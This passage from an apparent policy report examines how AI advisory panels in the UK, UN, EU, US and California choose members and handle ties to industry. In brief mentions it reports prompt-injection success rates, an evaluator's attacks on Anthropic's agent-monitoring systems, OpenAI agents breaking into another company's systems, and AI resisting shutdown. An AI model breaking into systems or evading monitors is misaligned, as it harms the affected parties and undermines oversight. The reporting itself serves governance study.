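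If panel members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat try to build a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. Members who still object to the near-final version can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The procedures give this right only to panel members, not to the report's writers.

Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* reports that the first edition's contributors said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 edition includes a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair. This probably makes it easier for a sceptic to join, since nobody has to endorse the whole document. It also means that a minister who reads a warning can't tell how many of the writers agree with it.

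### Where company employees take part

No writer in 2026 lists a frontier developer as an affiliation. This count uses the affiliation that each writer gave:

| Affiliation | Writers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University | 14 | Oxford, Stanford, Toronto |
| Public or academic research institute | 5 | Inria, Alan Turing Institute |
| Think tank, non-profit or other research organisation | 12 | Epoch AI, Carnegie Endowment, Apollo Research |
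| Independent | 2 | Stephen Clare, Girish Sastry |
| Frontier developer | 0 | |

None of the 24 senior advisers lists a company affiliation either, and 17 are at universities. The list leaves out former jobs, consultancy, grants and shares, so it shows less about the advisers' independence than the declarations the EU publishes for its panel.

Company employees take part as reviewers. The 18 companies that commented on the 2026 draft include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. The division between industry and civil society is somewhat imprecise, because the report lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies, under civil society. The report gives no affiliations for the 71 informal reviewers, so readers can't tell how many work for AI companies.

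Governments can also nominate company employees to the Expert Advisory Panel. Japan chose the chief technology officer of Sony, and Mexico chose the managing director of LobsterTel. Neither company develops frontier AI.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page claims that industry and governments had no influence over the first edition's content. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because the same page describes valuable comments from industry that the writers included "where needed". It would be more defensible to claim that no company could insist on a change. Publishing each company's comments with the writers' replies would let readers judge how much difference the comments made.

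Most company knowledge reaches the International AI Safety Report through published papers. The report marks references to companies' own work, such as papers by Anthropic and Scale AI, with an asterisk so readers can see where a finding depends on it. It also notes in the text when a figure comes from developers, as with the success rate of "prompt injection", in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Developers reported that these attacks succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries.

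A company's reviewer may know from an unpublished internal test that a sentence in the report is out of date, but the writers would have nothing to cite. The company also has more reason to correct a sentence that makes its model look dangerous than one that makes it look safe.

### The updates of October and November 2025

The first full edition came out in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had concluded that a single yearly publication was not enough, because important changes in the field could occur within months or even weeks. They began to publish "Key Updates", shorter reports on a few subjects. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for several risks, and the November update covered technical safeguards and companies' risk management.

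On one set of mainly software tasks, leading systems could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. The number of companies with a published framework for managing frontier risks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12.

Eighteen people wrote the October update and 13 wrote the November one. All of them are also listed as contributors to the 2026 edition, so the updates required no new recruitment. A team already working on a long report could release some of what it knew early. This is one of the main advantages of a standing panel, and the report has it in practice although it has no standing mandate.

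Fewer outsiders checked the updates. Besides the panel and the senior advisers, the October update lists five people who commented, and the November update lists three. Neither lists any companies or civil society organisations as reviewers. This lighter review seems reasonable for quick updates on a narrow subject, particularly when a fully reviewed edition is due a few months later.

The timing was less good because nearly nine months passed between the first edition and the October update, and then three publications appeared within five months. Policymakers waited longest when they had only the January text to rely on. Updates in May and September, for example, would have spread the work better, though the writers might have had less new evidence for each one.

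### Criticism of the scope and the contributors

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), a group of 24 authors from several policy institutes, wrote an early assessment of the report. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* summarises their view that the report had achieved a lot quickly, but that its design gave it a narrow scope, a limited set of stakeholders and a short initial mandate. Two of the group, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, later helped to write the 2026 edition.

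The mandate has continued past its first term, but the scope has narrowed. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition drops these subjects to focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio writes that the team made the change after extensive consultation, that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the UN panel's work.

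The division of labour makes sense if the UN panel properly covers the topics that the International AI Safety Report leaves out. If the panel also focuses too much on frontier risks, as critics in Tech Policy Press argued, neither body may cover topics such as biased hiring software or the water use of data centres, because each has left them to the other.

Bengio thinks the media and the public pay too little attention to some risks. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he pointed to companies that might use AI to build monopolies and politicians who might use it to hold on to power. As chair, he has the final decision on the report's scope, but the 2026 edition has no chapter devoted to concentrated power, though it has chapters on jobs and human autonomy.

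The choice of writers is open to a similar objection, because a chair who can appoint whoever he likes will tend to appoint people he or his staff know. Several of the 12 writers in the third row of the table work at organisations that exist largely because of worries about advanced AI. Almost all 33 writers are at institutions in Europe or North America, with Concordia AI in Beijing the clearest exception. The senior advisers are more varied, and include people at universities in Brazil, Chile and China. Another adviser is Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent sceptic of predictions that AI will soon transform the world, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. So the chair has not only picked people who agree with him. But the geographical breadth that the report advertises comes mostly from the Expert Advisory Panel, which does not write the text.

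### Did the light mandate help recruitment?

Direct appointment saved time because it let Bengio skip the call for applications and the scoring. The UK commissioned him in November 2023, announced the panel the following February and published an interim report in May 2024. The European Commission took almost a year to fill the seats on its Scientific Panel.

It is harder to establish whether the light mandate made scientists more willing to join, though the terms look attractive. Under the procedures, writers have their names published and share the credit, which universities evidently value. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025), for example, publicised the part Princeton's researchers played. EFSA's scientists, by contrast, got little career benefit from their panel work. The report's success also fits the finding that scientists were more common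 on the European Commission's informal groups.

But people may have joined for reasons unrelated to the mandate. An invitation from Bengio, one of the most famous researchers in the field, is hard to turn down. The subject had also suddenly become prominent, and some 30 governments had promised to support the report. Many people applied to the UN's panel, which has a formal charter, before anyone knew that Bengio would co-chair it, so the subject and the UN's name must have been enough to attract many of them.

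The overlap with the EU's Scientific Panel supports the same conclusion. At least eight of that panel's 60 members contributed to the 2026 edition: Maksym Andriushchenko and Charlotte Stix as writers, Fredrik Heintz as a senior adviser, and five others, including the panel's chair, as informal reviewers. These eight were willing to serve under both the panel's detailed legal charter and the report's light mandate. They can't represent scientists who refused either role, and the published lists don't include refusals.

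### What keeps the report going

The British government provides most of the support. In January 2025 it agreed with the participating countries to supply the secretariat until they found "a suitable long-term international home", and it confirmed Bengio as chair for that year. He also chaired the 2026 edition, whose secretariat had nine staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and five at his institute, Mila. The British state owns the copyright.

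The secretariat has no vote on the content, but it advises the chair on whom to appoint, compiles the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. This gives civil servants some practical influence over the report. There is no sign that they have misused this influence, but contributions from several governments would make the report less dependent on one.

The writers have worked to deadlines set by international summits. The interim report was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition for the Paris summit in February 2025, and the second for the India summit in February 2026. If governments lost interest in these summits, the report would lose its main audience and its timetable.

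The panel's list included a US Commerce Department official in July 2025, but the United States is missing from the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. Its withdrawal did little damage to the writing, because nominees only advise and American scientists continued to take part. Nine of the 33 writers work at US universities. As with the UN panel, the withdrawal may matter more for the report's influence.

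At the end of 2026, the second edition was still the latest full report. The arrangement survived a change of government in Britain in 2024 despite its weak legal basis. But it depends on a temporary promise from Britain, where a future minister could withdraw the secretariat without changing any law. It also depends on a chair who now has to produce the UN panel's annual report as well.

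## American advisory bodies on AI

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration set out to close federal committees. This threatened American advisory bodies more than Britain's change of government had threatened the International AI Safety Report. Congress had created one AI committee by statute, and the Department of Homeland Security had set up another on President Biden's orders. Trump re-established a third body, the presidential science council. California's governor had asked a temporary group led by academics for advice on frontier models.

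### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the Secretary of Commerce to establish a National AI Advisory Committee to advise the President. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section lists 13 subjects for the committee to advise on, including competitiveness, the workforce and international cooperation. The two most relevant to frontier risk are the state of AI science, including progress towards artificial general intelligence, and whether federal AI policy adequately addresses safety and security.

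The statute requires members with a range of backgrounds, from universities and companies to civil rights groups and federal laboratories. It does not say how many members there must be, how often they must meet or how much money they get. Those details are in the charter, which the department can change. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), from the standards agency that supports the committee, sets these terms:

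- between 9 and 35 members, who normally serve for three years but can lose their seats at the Secretary's discretion
- at least two meetings a year
- estimated running costs of $750,000 a year, plus the equivalent of two full-time staff
- travel expenses but no pay for members.

The committee cannot meet unless a federal official calls or approves the meeting and its agenda. NIST may appoint outside specialists to help, but they cannot vote or join the deliberations. Outside specialists have a much larger role in EFSA's working groups.

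Congress exempted the committee from the usual two-year limit. The charter lists the committee's duration as "continuing", but the charter itself expires in September 2028, four years after its filing date, and the department will then have to renew it.

The statute also requires a subcommittee on law enforcement, which covers matters such as bias in facial recognition. Under the statute, this subcommittee advises the President, but the charter requires its advice to go through the full committee, as is usual for subcommittees. NIST can create other subcommittees, but neither document requires one on frontier models.

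The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) was established in April 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), although its first report was due by January of that year. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* announced the first appointments. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists Miriam Vogel, who ran the non-profit EqualAI, as chair, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, as vice chair. Other members included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, a union official and several professors. According to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024), the Commerce Department added four more in September 2024, including an energy company executive and the chief operating officer of Arizona State University. These choices suggest that the department wanted breadth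 more than expertise in frontier models.

The committee kept working after Trump took office. In January 2025 it approved ten recommendations for him, as FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* reported, and in March it voted on the finished report. Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025) lists the ten subjects, which include education, health, small business and law enforcement. Of the ten, standards and governance is the closest to frontier risk.

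Since then, the committee has shown little sign of activity. According to NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* page, the terms of the chair and vice chair were due to end in April 2025. That month, NIST (2025) was still inviting nominations. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, updated in July 2026, listed no scheduled meetings. It still invited nominations and suggested that members might advise on Trump's AI Action Plan, but readers had to send an email to find out who the members were. These pages do not show whether the committee has the nine members its charter requires.

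The law requires a report at least every three years. If the March 2025 report counts, the committee could publish nothing more until 2028 and still meet the deadline. Congress may revisit these terms, since the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) hearing was meant to inform a renewal of the Act.

### The Homeland Security board

Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board. Its task was to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and airports. The department announced 22 members in April 2024. Sorted by their main job at the time, they divide as follows:

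| Main job | Members | Share (rounded) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company executive | 13 | 59% | Altman (OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Pichai (Alphabet), Bastian (Delta Air Lines) |
| Civil society or think tank | 5 | 23% | Givens (Center for Democracy & Technology), Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
| Public official | 3 | 14% | Moore (Governor of Maryland), Harrell (Mayor of Seattle) |
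| Academic | 1 | 5% | Li (Stanford) |

Critics objected that the companies selling AI would be advising the government on how to make it safe. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, defended the executives, saying they understood that the board was not there to bring them business. He also wanted practical advice, which would require cooperation from the companies that build AI and those that run infrastructure.

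That was a fair reason to include company executives, but it doesn't explain why ten of the 13 ran technology companies. The other three led Delta, the oil company Occidental and the defence manufacturer Northrop Grumman. A board on infrastructure could have used more people who operate it. The board also had only one academic, so hardly anybody who didn't work for a competitor could challenge a developer's technical claims. Chief executives can commit their companies to a policy, but they seldom know how a safety test went.

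In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for safe AI among cloud providers, developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government.

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The dismissal letter cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", Reuters reported. A spokesperson said the department would not tolerate committees whose agendas undermined the President's, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. In a letter of 29 January published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers, but objected that the department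 had dismissed the existing members before it had qualified replacements ready.

The AI board itself, whose members had included the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, existed on paper for another seven weeks. DHS then abolished it and several other committees in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's page *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025), the notice relied on a 19 February executive order directing officials to identify unnecessary committees.

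### The President's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a group of volunteers from outside the federal government. Trump re-established it in January 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), the council would have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government.

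President Trump named no members to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for 14 months. In September 2025, GAO included the council in a list of ten groups that help oversee federal AI or advise on it, although the council still had no members. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) announced the first members on 25 March 2026. Business Standard's *Trump names Huang, Zuckerberg to 13-member science and tech council* reported that there were 13, with more to follow.

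Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) reproduces the official list. Grouped by the business for which each person is best known, it looks like this:

| Business | Members |
|---|---|
| Building AI models | Sergey Brin (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
| Chips, servers and cloud computing | Safra Catz and Larry Ellison (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD) |
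| Investment and cryptocurrency | Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam, David Friedberg |
| Nuclear energy | Jacob DeWitte, Bob Mumgaard |
| Academic research | John Martinis |

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, co-chair the council. Martinis, a physicist known for his work on quantum computers, is the only academic researcher. In *White House Announces PCAST Members*, Taylor (2026) noted that the council had almost no university scientists. Huang and Su had also served on the Homeland Security board, so these two executives were evidently not the reason the administration objected to that board.

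The council had only a general brief that included AI until October 2026, when it got a specific job on frontier risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 15 October a new White House task force agreed to commission a report from the council on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Sacks will lead a risk study for the task force, presumably this report. The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton, a Trump loyalist* reports that Sacks resigned as Trump's AI adviser in March but kept his post on the council.

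This question is important, but the council's members are poorly suited to answering it. Zuckerberg and Brin would help assess how well developers control their models while holding large stakes in two of those developers. None of the 13 members comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, which avoids one conflict of interest but creates another, because rivals would be judging those companies. Huang's and Su's companies sell the chips these models run on. The EU's Scientific Panel excludes current employees of AI providers to avoid such conflicts. The council could still do good work if it recused these members, or if it gave the drafting to outside scientists and published their names.

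### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The task force that ordered the report is not itself an advisory panel. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 as the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI, days after the heads of leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* names four members, all of them federal officials:

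| Member | Government post | Part in the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Leads the task force |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer, Defense Department | Reporting and response committee |
| Scott Kupor | Director, Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure committee |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman, Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility committee |

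Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes the committees. The task force also has a working group on carrying out the accord, led by two officials, Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The announcements up to mid-October do not describe any new panel of independent experts.

The task force adopted a charter at its first meeting, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover it because its members are all federal officials. The Act would apply only if the task force set up a committee with outside members.

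According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. But its officials will choose whom to hear and how much weight to give them. Scientists are not on that list, and unless the task force consults them separately, they will depend for a say on a council with one academic member.

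Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* reports that the task force must cover AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal government's role. It has 120 days, ending in February 2027, which is less time than the European Commission or the UN took just to choose their panels. Using an existing council avoids the delay of choosing a panel but limits the government to the council's current members.

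### California's working group

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. At the same time, he announced that he had asked a group of experts to help the state work out better rules.

Newsom picked the leaders without an open call. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who was then on the Homeland Security board; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Other researchers, many of them from the same three institutions, joined as writers. The lead writers were Scott Singer and Rishi Bommasani, who later proposed that NeurIPS build scientific consensus on AI.

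Academic members were not necessarily neutral. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had recently co-founded an AI company. Newsom could reasonably want her expertise, but choosing a critic of the bill he had just vetoed to advise on the next one invited suspicion. An open call for members, or published reasons for the choice, would have reduced it.

The group published a draft in March 2025 and gave the public about three weeks to comment. Companies could respond like anybody else, but no seats were reserved for them. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June, about nine months after the veto. It took no position on any particular bill. In September Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI by Scott Wiener, the state senator who had also written SB 1047. Its main provisions can be set beside the group's advice:

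| The working group's advice | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| More openness about safety practices and testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must publish reports on new frontier models |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Developers may not punish certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers |
| A system for reporting harmful incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office |
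| Risk assessment by third parties, with legal protection for researchers | No compulsory audit, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Thresholds that do not rest on computing power alone | Applies above 10^26 operations of training, with heavier duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million |

The match is close, but the working group was not responsible for all of it. Wiener's bill already protected whistleblowers before the draft report appeared. The report's influence is clearer on transparency and incident reporting, which Wiener added in July, after the final version, citing the report. The legislature took up the group's advice selectively. The advice on third parties had the least effect, and of the five subjects it is probably the one that would have cost developers most.

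### What a legal basis protects

Statutory status seems to protect a committee from abolition. Trump's 2025 order on committees directed agencies to end those that the law did not require, according to a report reposted by Saving Seafood. The Commerce Department's ocean and weather agency ended four in response. The Census Project's *Trump Administration Officially Disbands Census Advisory Committees* (2025) describes the department ending other committees, including a scientific one. The statutory National AI Advisory Committee, in the same department, formally remained in existence. This is fairly good evidence because the same officials were applying the same order, although they may also have found an AI committee more useful than one on the census.

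As at the EPA, members have much less protection than their committee. More independent positions may be no safer. In April 2026 the administration dismissed members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, the country's main funder of basic research. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* that they received an email saying their positions were "terminated, effective immediately". Congress had created that board too, and had given it both an advisory role and a share in running the agency.

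A legal requirement to meet does not guarantee that a committee stays active. The Labor Department's council on pensions and health benefits must by statute meet four times a year, but Bloomberg Law's *DOL Benefits Advisory Council Pause Sows Doubts About Its Fate* (2025) reported in June 2025 that it had not met since Trump took office. The AI committee's requirement is weaker, because its minimum of two meetings is set only in its charter. Its budget is no more secure, since the $750,000 is its own department's estimate of costs and the section of the law that creates the committee does not set aside any money.

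Influence depends even less on legal form. In November 2023 the national committee recommended a system for reporting harmful AI incidents. California's temporary working group gave similar advice in 2025, and it became state law within four months. The group was not created by statute, but the governor had asked for its advice and a legislator had a bill ready to amend. The task force in Washington was only starting on the subject in October 2026, when Michael's role included developing ways for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and other problems.

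## Choosing members from universities and AI companies

President Trump appointed mainly technology executives and investors to his science council, while the European Commission barred current employees of AI providers from its Scientific Panel. A government setting up a new panel has many options between these two, but choosing is hard because the people who know most about a frontier model usually have a stake in it.

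### What each kind of member knows

| Source of members | What they offer | What they often lack | Likely ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| University scientists | Knowledge of published research, freedom to publish | Unpublished test results and training methods | Company grants, computing credits, consulting, shares |
| Staff of frontier developers | Current knowledge of how a model was trained, tested and secured | Freedom to disclose it | Salary and shares |
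| Former staff | Experience of how a developer makes decisions | Up-to-date knowledge | Unsold shares, former colleagues |
| Independent evaluators | Experience of testing several developers' models | Control over their own access | Developers' money or permission |
| Specialists in security, biology or safety engineering | Knowledge of what an attack or accident involves | Knowledge of AI models | Ties to other industries |

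Evaluators have recently gained closer access to developers' internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two visits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, but they could not query the model involved.

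Evaluators like these would bring a panel knowledge that most professors don't have. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier companies largely control who does this work and who pays for it. A panel member whose employer needs a developer's permission for its next project has a reason not to criticize that developer. A 2026 Illinois law will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. More people will then learn how to examine frontier models, but the problem may grow because more of them will depend on developers for work.

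Specialists from other fields are easy to overlook. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to bring in extra expertise for subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. A virologist can judge whether a model's instructions would help somebody grow a dangerous virus, which a professor of machine learning usually can't. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, also suggests people who test defence technology. Such specialists are probably less likely to own shares in an AI company, and AI companies compete less to hire them.

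### Academics' own ties

Research grants are the easiest of academics' ties to AI companies to trace. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies were the main funders. A government should therefore be able to find AI professors without company grants, although it may struggle in narrow fields such as frontier model testing.

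Computing is a less visible tie to companies. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) argues that most academics lack their own large datasets and computers and have to rely on technology companies for them. A company may give a laboratory computing credits instead of cash, and a professor whose students need the credits to finish their theses has as much to lose as one with a grant. A declaration form that asks only about "funding" could miss these credits.

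Some academics also hold a company post. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper on language-processing research, treats this as a conflict of interest whether or not the person acts on it. It cites a study in which fewer than 5% of authors across research disciplines had both a university and a company affiliation. Publications need not list consulting work or shareholdings, so officials have to ask about them.

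Researchers disagree about how much harm these ties do. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) regards technology companies' funding of academic AI research as a serious conflict of interest and compares it with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) reports similar criticism, but also cites earlier work in which industry-funded academics published more and could study more novel topics. A company grant may make a panel member both better informed and less independent.

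Asking members to declare their ties will not reveal all of them. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, including funding, employment and collaboration with company staff. At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the papers, and in 42% of the 227 papers whose authors had explicitly declared no competing interests.

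These percentages are high partly because the definition was broad. A paper counted as having a tie if even one author had recently written a paper with a Google employee, and only 21% of individual authors had a tie. But the method also missed many ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who edited the papers and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded these editors. A panel's staff should therefore compare each member's declaration with their CV and publications, which the FDA does not do for its committees.

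The most prominent researchers were also the most likely to have ties, and almost all authors with six or more papers in the sample had at least one. If AI research is similar, a strict ban on ties would exclude few scientists overall but many of the famous ones ministers think of first.

### Skill in machine learning and knowledge of risk

Officials may assume that anyone who can build an AI model understands how it could cause a catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested something close to this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew various concepts. Most were academics, and all had graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it:

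| Concept | Meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method | 2% | 0% |
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |

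People who knew AI safety ideas were more worried about AI risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. Being worried could also lead people to read the research.

The survey is small, and only about 10% of those invited replied. Familiarity with a term is also a rough measure of knowledge, since a scientist may understand why an AI system would resist being turned off without having heard of "instrumental convergence". But the gap between 2% and 63% is too large to dismiss. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with the machine learning concepts, so a panel needs both groups.

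Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating machine learning publications as proof that someone can assess catastrophic risk. She was writing about a board with binding powers over a government-run AI project, but the same point applies to advisers.

If people who know the concepts of AI risk tend to be more worried about it, a panel chosen for that knowledge will lean towards worry, and critics will say that the government chose its answer in advance. It would be fairer to choose people who have done serious work on a particular risk, including those whose work found the risk to be small.

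*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a similar test for a Delphi study, which questions experts over several rounds. Each of its 272 experts had at least two years of professional work on AI risk or at least three substantive publications. Of the 227 whose employer is known, 102 (45%) worked at universities and nine (4%) at frontier AI companies. These shares may only reflect whom the organisers approached, but they show that a panel can recruit a large group with a record in AI risk almost entirely from outside the frontier companies. Geography was a bigger weakness, because about 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe.

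### Five rules for company employees

| Rule | Effect on knowledge | Effect on independence | Effect on recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Loses current inside knowledge | Removes employers' influence over members, but not academics' ties | Shrinks the pool |
| Capped minority of seats | Brings inside knowledge into every discussion | Companies cannot win a vote alone but can tip a close one | Widens the pool, but may put off critics of industry |
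| Membership with recusal | Keeps experts for most questions | Good for narrow questions, poor for general ones | Widens the pool, but adds paperwork |
| Non-voting role | Much the same as a capped minority | Protects the vote but not the discussion | Company staff may see little point in serving |
| Evidence to an independent panel | Depends on what companies disclose | Strong, if the panel chooses the questions | Asks little of company staff, but shrinks the pool of members |

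These claims about effects are mostly judgements. The evidence from the FDA, the EPA and EFSA covers individual rules on very different committees, and none of it compares all five rules on panels with the same task.

A panel that excludes company employees, as the EU's does, can still learn some of what they know. Former staff can explain how developers work, evaluators can describe what they found, and the panel can question current staff without giving them seats. The EU also filled all 60 places on its panel despite excluding company employees. But such a panel lacks knowledge that only current staff have, such as how a company secured a model last month, and critics can fairly object that it may misunderstand the systems it judges. Ho and colleagues wanted an international commission to choose experts "who work at the cutting edge of technological development", which for frontier models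 usually means working at a company.

A government could limit company employees to a minority of the panel, such as three seats out of 15. They would hear the whole discussion and could correct mistakes before the panel published them. However, the other 12 members may defer to them as the only people on the panel who have trained a frontier model, and three votes are often enough to decide a close question.

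Supporters could reply that the three should come from competing companies, so that each has a reason to expose the others' exaggerations. The FDA's experience slightly supports this, since members with ties to several drug companies did not vote detectably differently from members with none. Competition helps less when the question is whether to regulate the whole industry, because the companies may all want the same answer. The government would also have to explain why some developers got seats and others didn't.

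A recusal rule, which requires members to withdraw from questions where they have a conflict of interest, suits a committee that considers one company's product at a time, as the FDA's drug committees do. But many of a frontier AI panel's questions would affect every developer, so a developer's employee would have to withdraw from most of the important work. Even when a question concerns a single developer, a competitor's employee has an interest in the answer.

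There is a strong argument against relying on recusal for company employees, but recusal still works for smaller ties. A professor with a grant from one developer can withdraw when the panel discusses that developer's model and take part in everything else. The panel needs enough members in each field to do without one of them, and staff with time to check declarations of interest. In 2017, the EPA's ethics office lacked the time and staff to check them.

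In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which was considering how the United States should use nuclear energy and the atomic bomb. The physicists were not full members and had no vote. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a poor model and wants technical experts to be full members, so that their role is more than token. She notes that many scientists on the bomb project disagreed with the four about using the bomb on Japan.

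Her objection is weaker for company employees. The physicists were independent experts without a vote, whereas here company employees would have no vote so that independent experts can overrule people with a stake. A more serious problem is that a persuasive engineer can sway the discussion without voting. The panel can reduce that influence by asking non-voting participants to leave before it deliberates and drafts, and by publishing their written comments, though some company staff will then decide that attending is a waste of time.

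**Evidence to an independent panel.** Under this rule, companies have no seats on the panel, but they submit documents and send staff to answer questions. Companies could easily choose favourable evidence, and even invited investigators do not always get what they need, as the visit to OpenAI showed. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators working inside a company should by default get any information they request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. A panel could ask for the same terms, but a company that dislikes the questions could still refuse, so the rule works best when the panel has a legal power to demand documents.

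A combination of these rules looks better than any one of them. The panel could exclude current company employees from membership but take evidence from them, and members with lesser ties to companies could recuse themselves when those ties conflict with the panel's work. This would give the panel access to company knowledge without giving companies a vote. A government that cannot demand evidence would have a stronger case for including non-voting company participants, because it might otherwise learn very little.

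### Shares, disclosure and cooling-off periods

Several proposals from 2026 deal with the financial ties of people who check AI companies. None of the four below was written for an advisory panel:

| Proposal | Written for | Relevant terms |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors | No direct shares in the audited company for lead auditors; others disclose theirs; public registers of ties; cooling-off periods in both directions |
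| Charnock and colleagues | Evaluators inside a company | Vetting of staff and contractual cooling-off periods, partly to protect company secrets |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Supervisors who could stop a company's work | Fixed terms, declared interests, a cooling-off period, pay from a fund to which all the companies contribute |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Organisations that verify AI systems | Separation of the company that pays from the people who evaluate |

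In *Who Can Say No?*, the paper the third row refers to, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) admit that qualified people often have worked for a frontier laboratory or will do so later, and that rules can only reduce this dependence and make it more visible. Three of them declare that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

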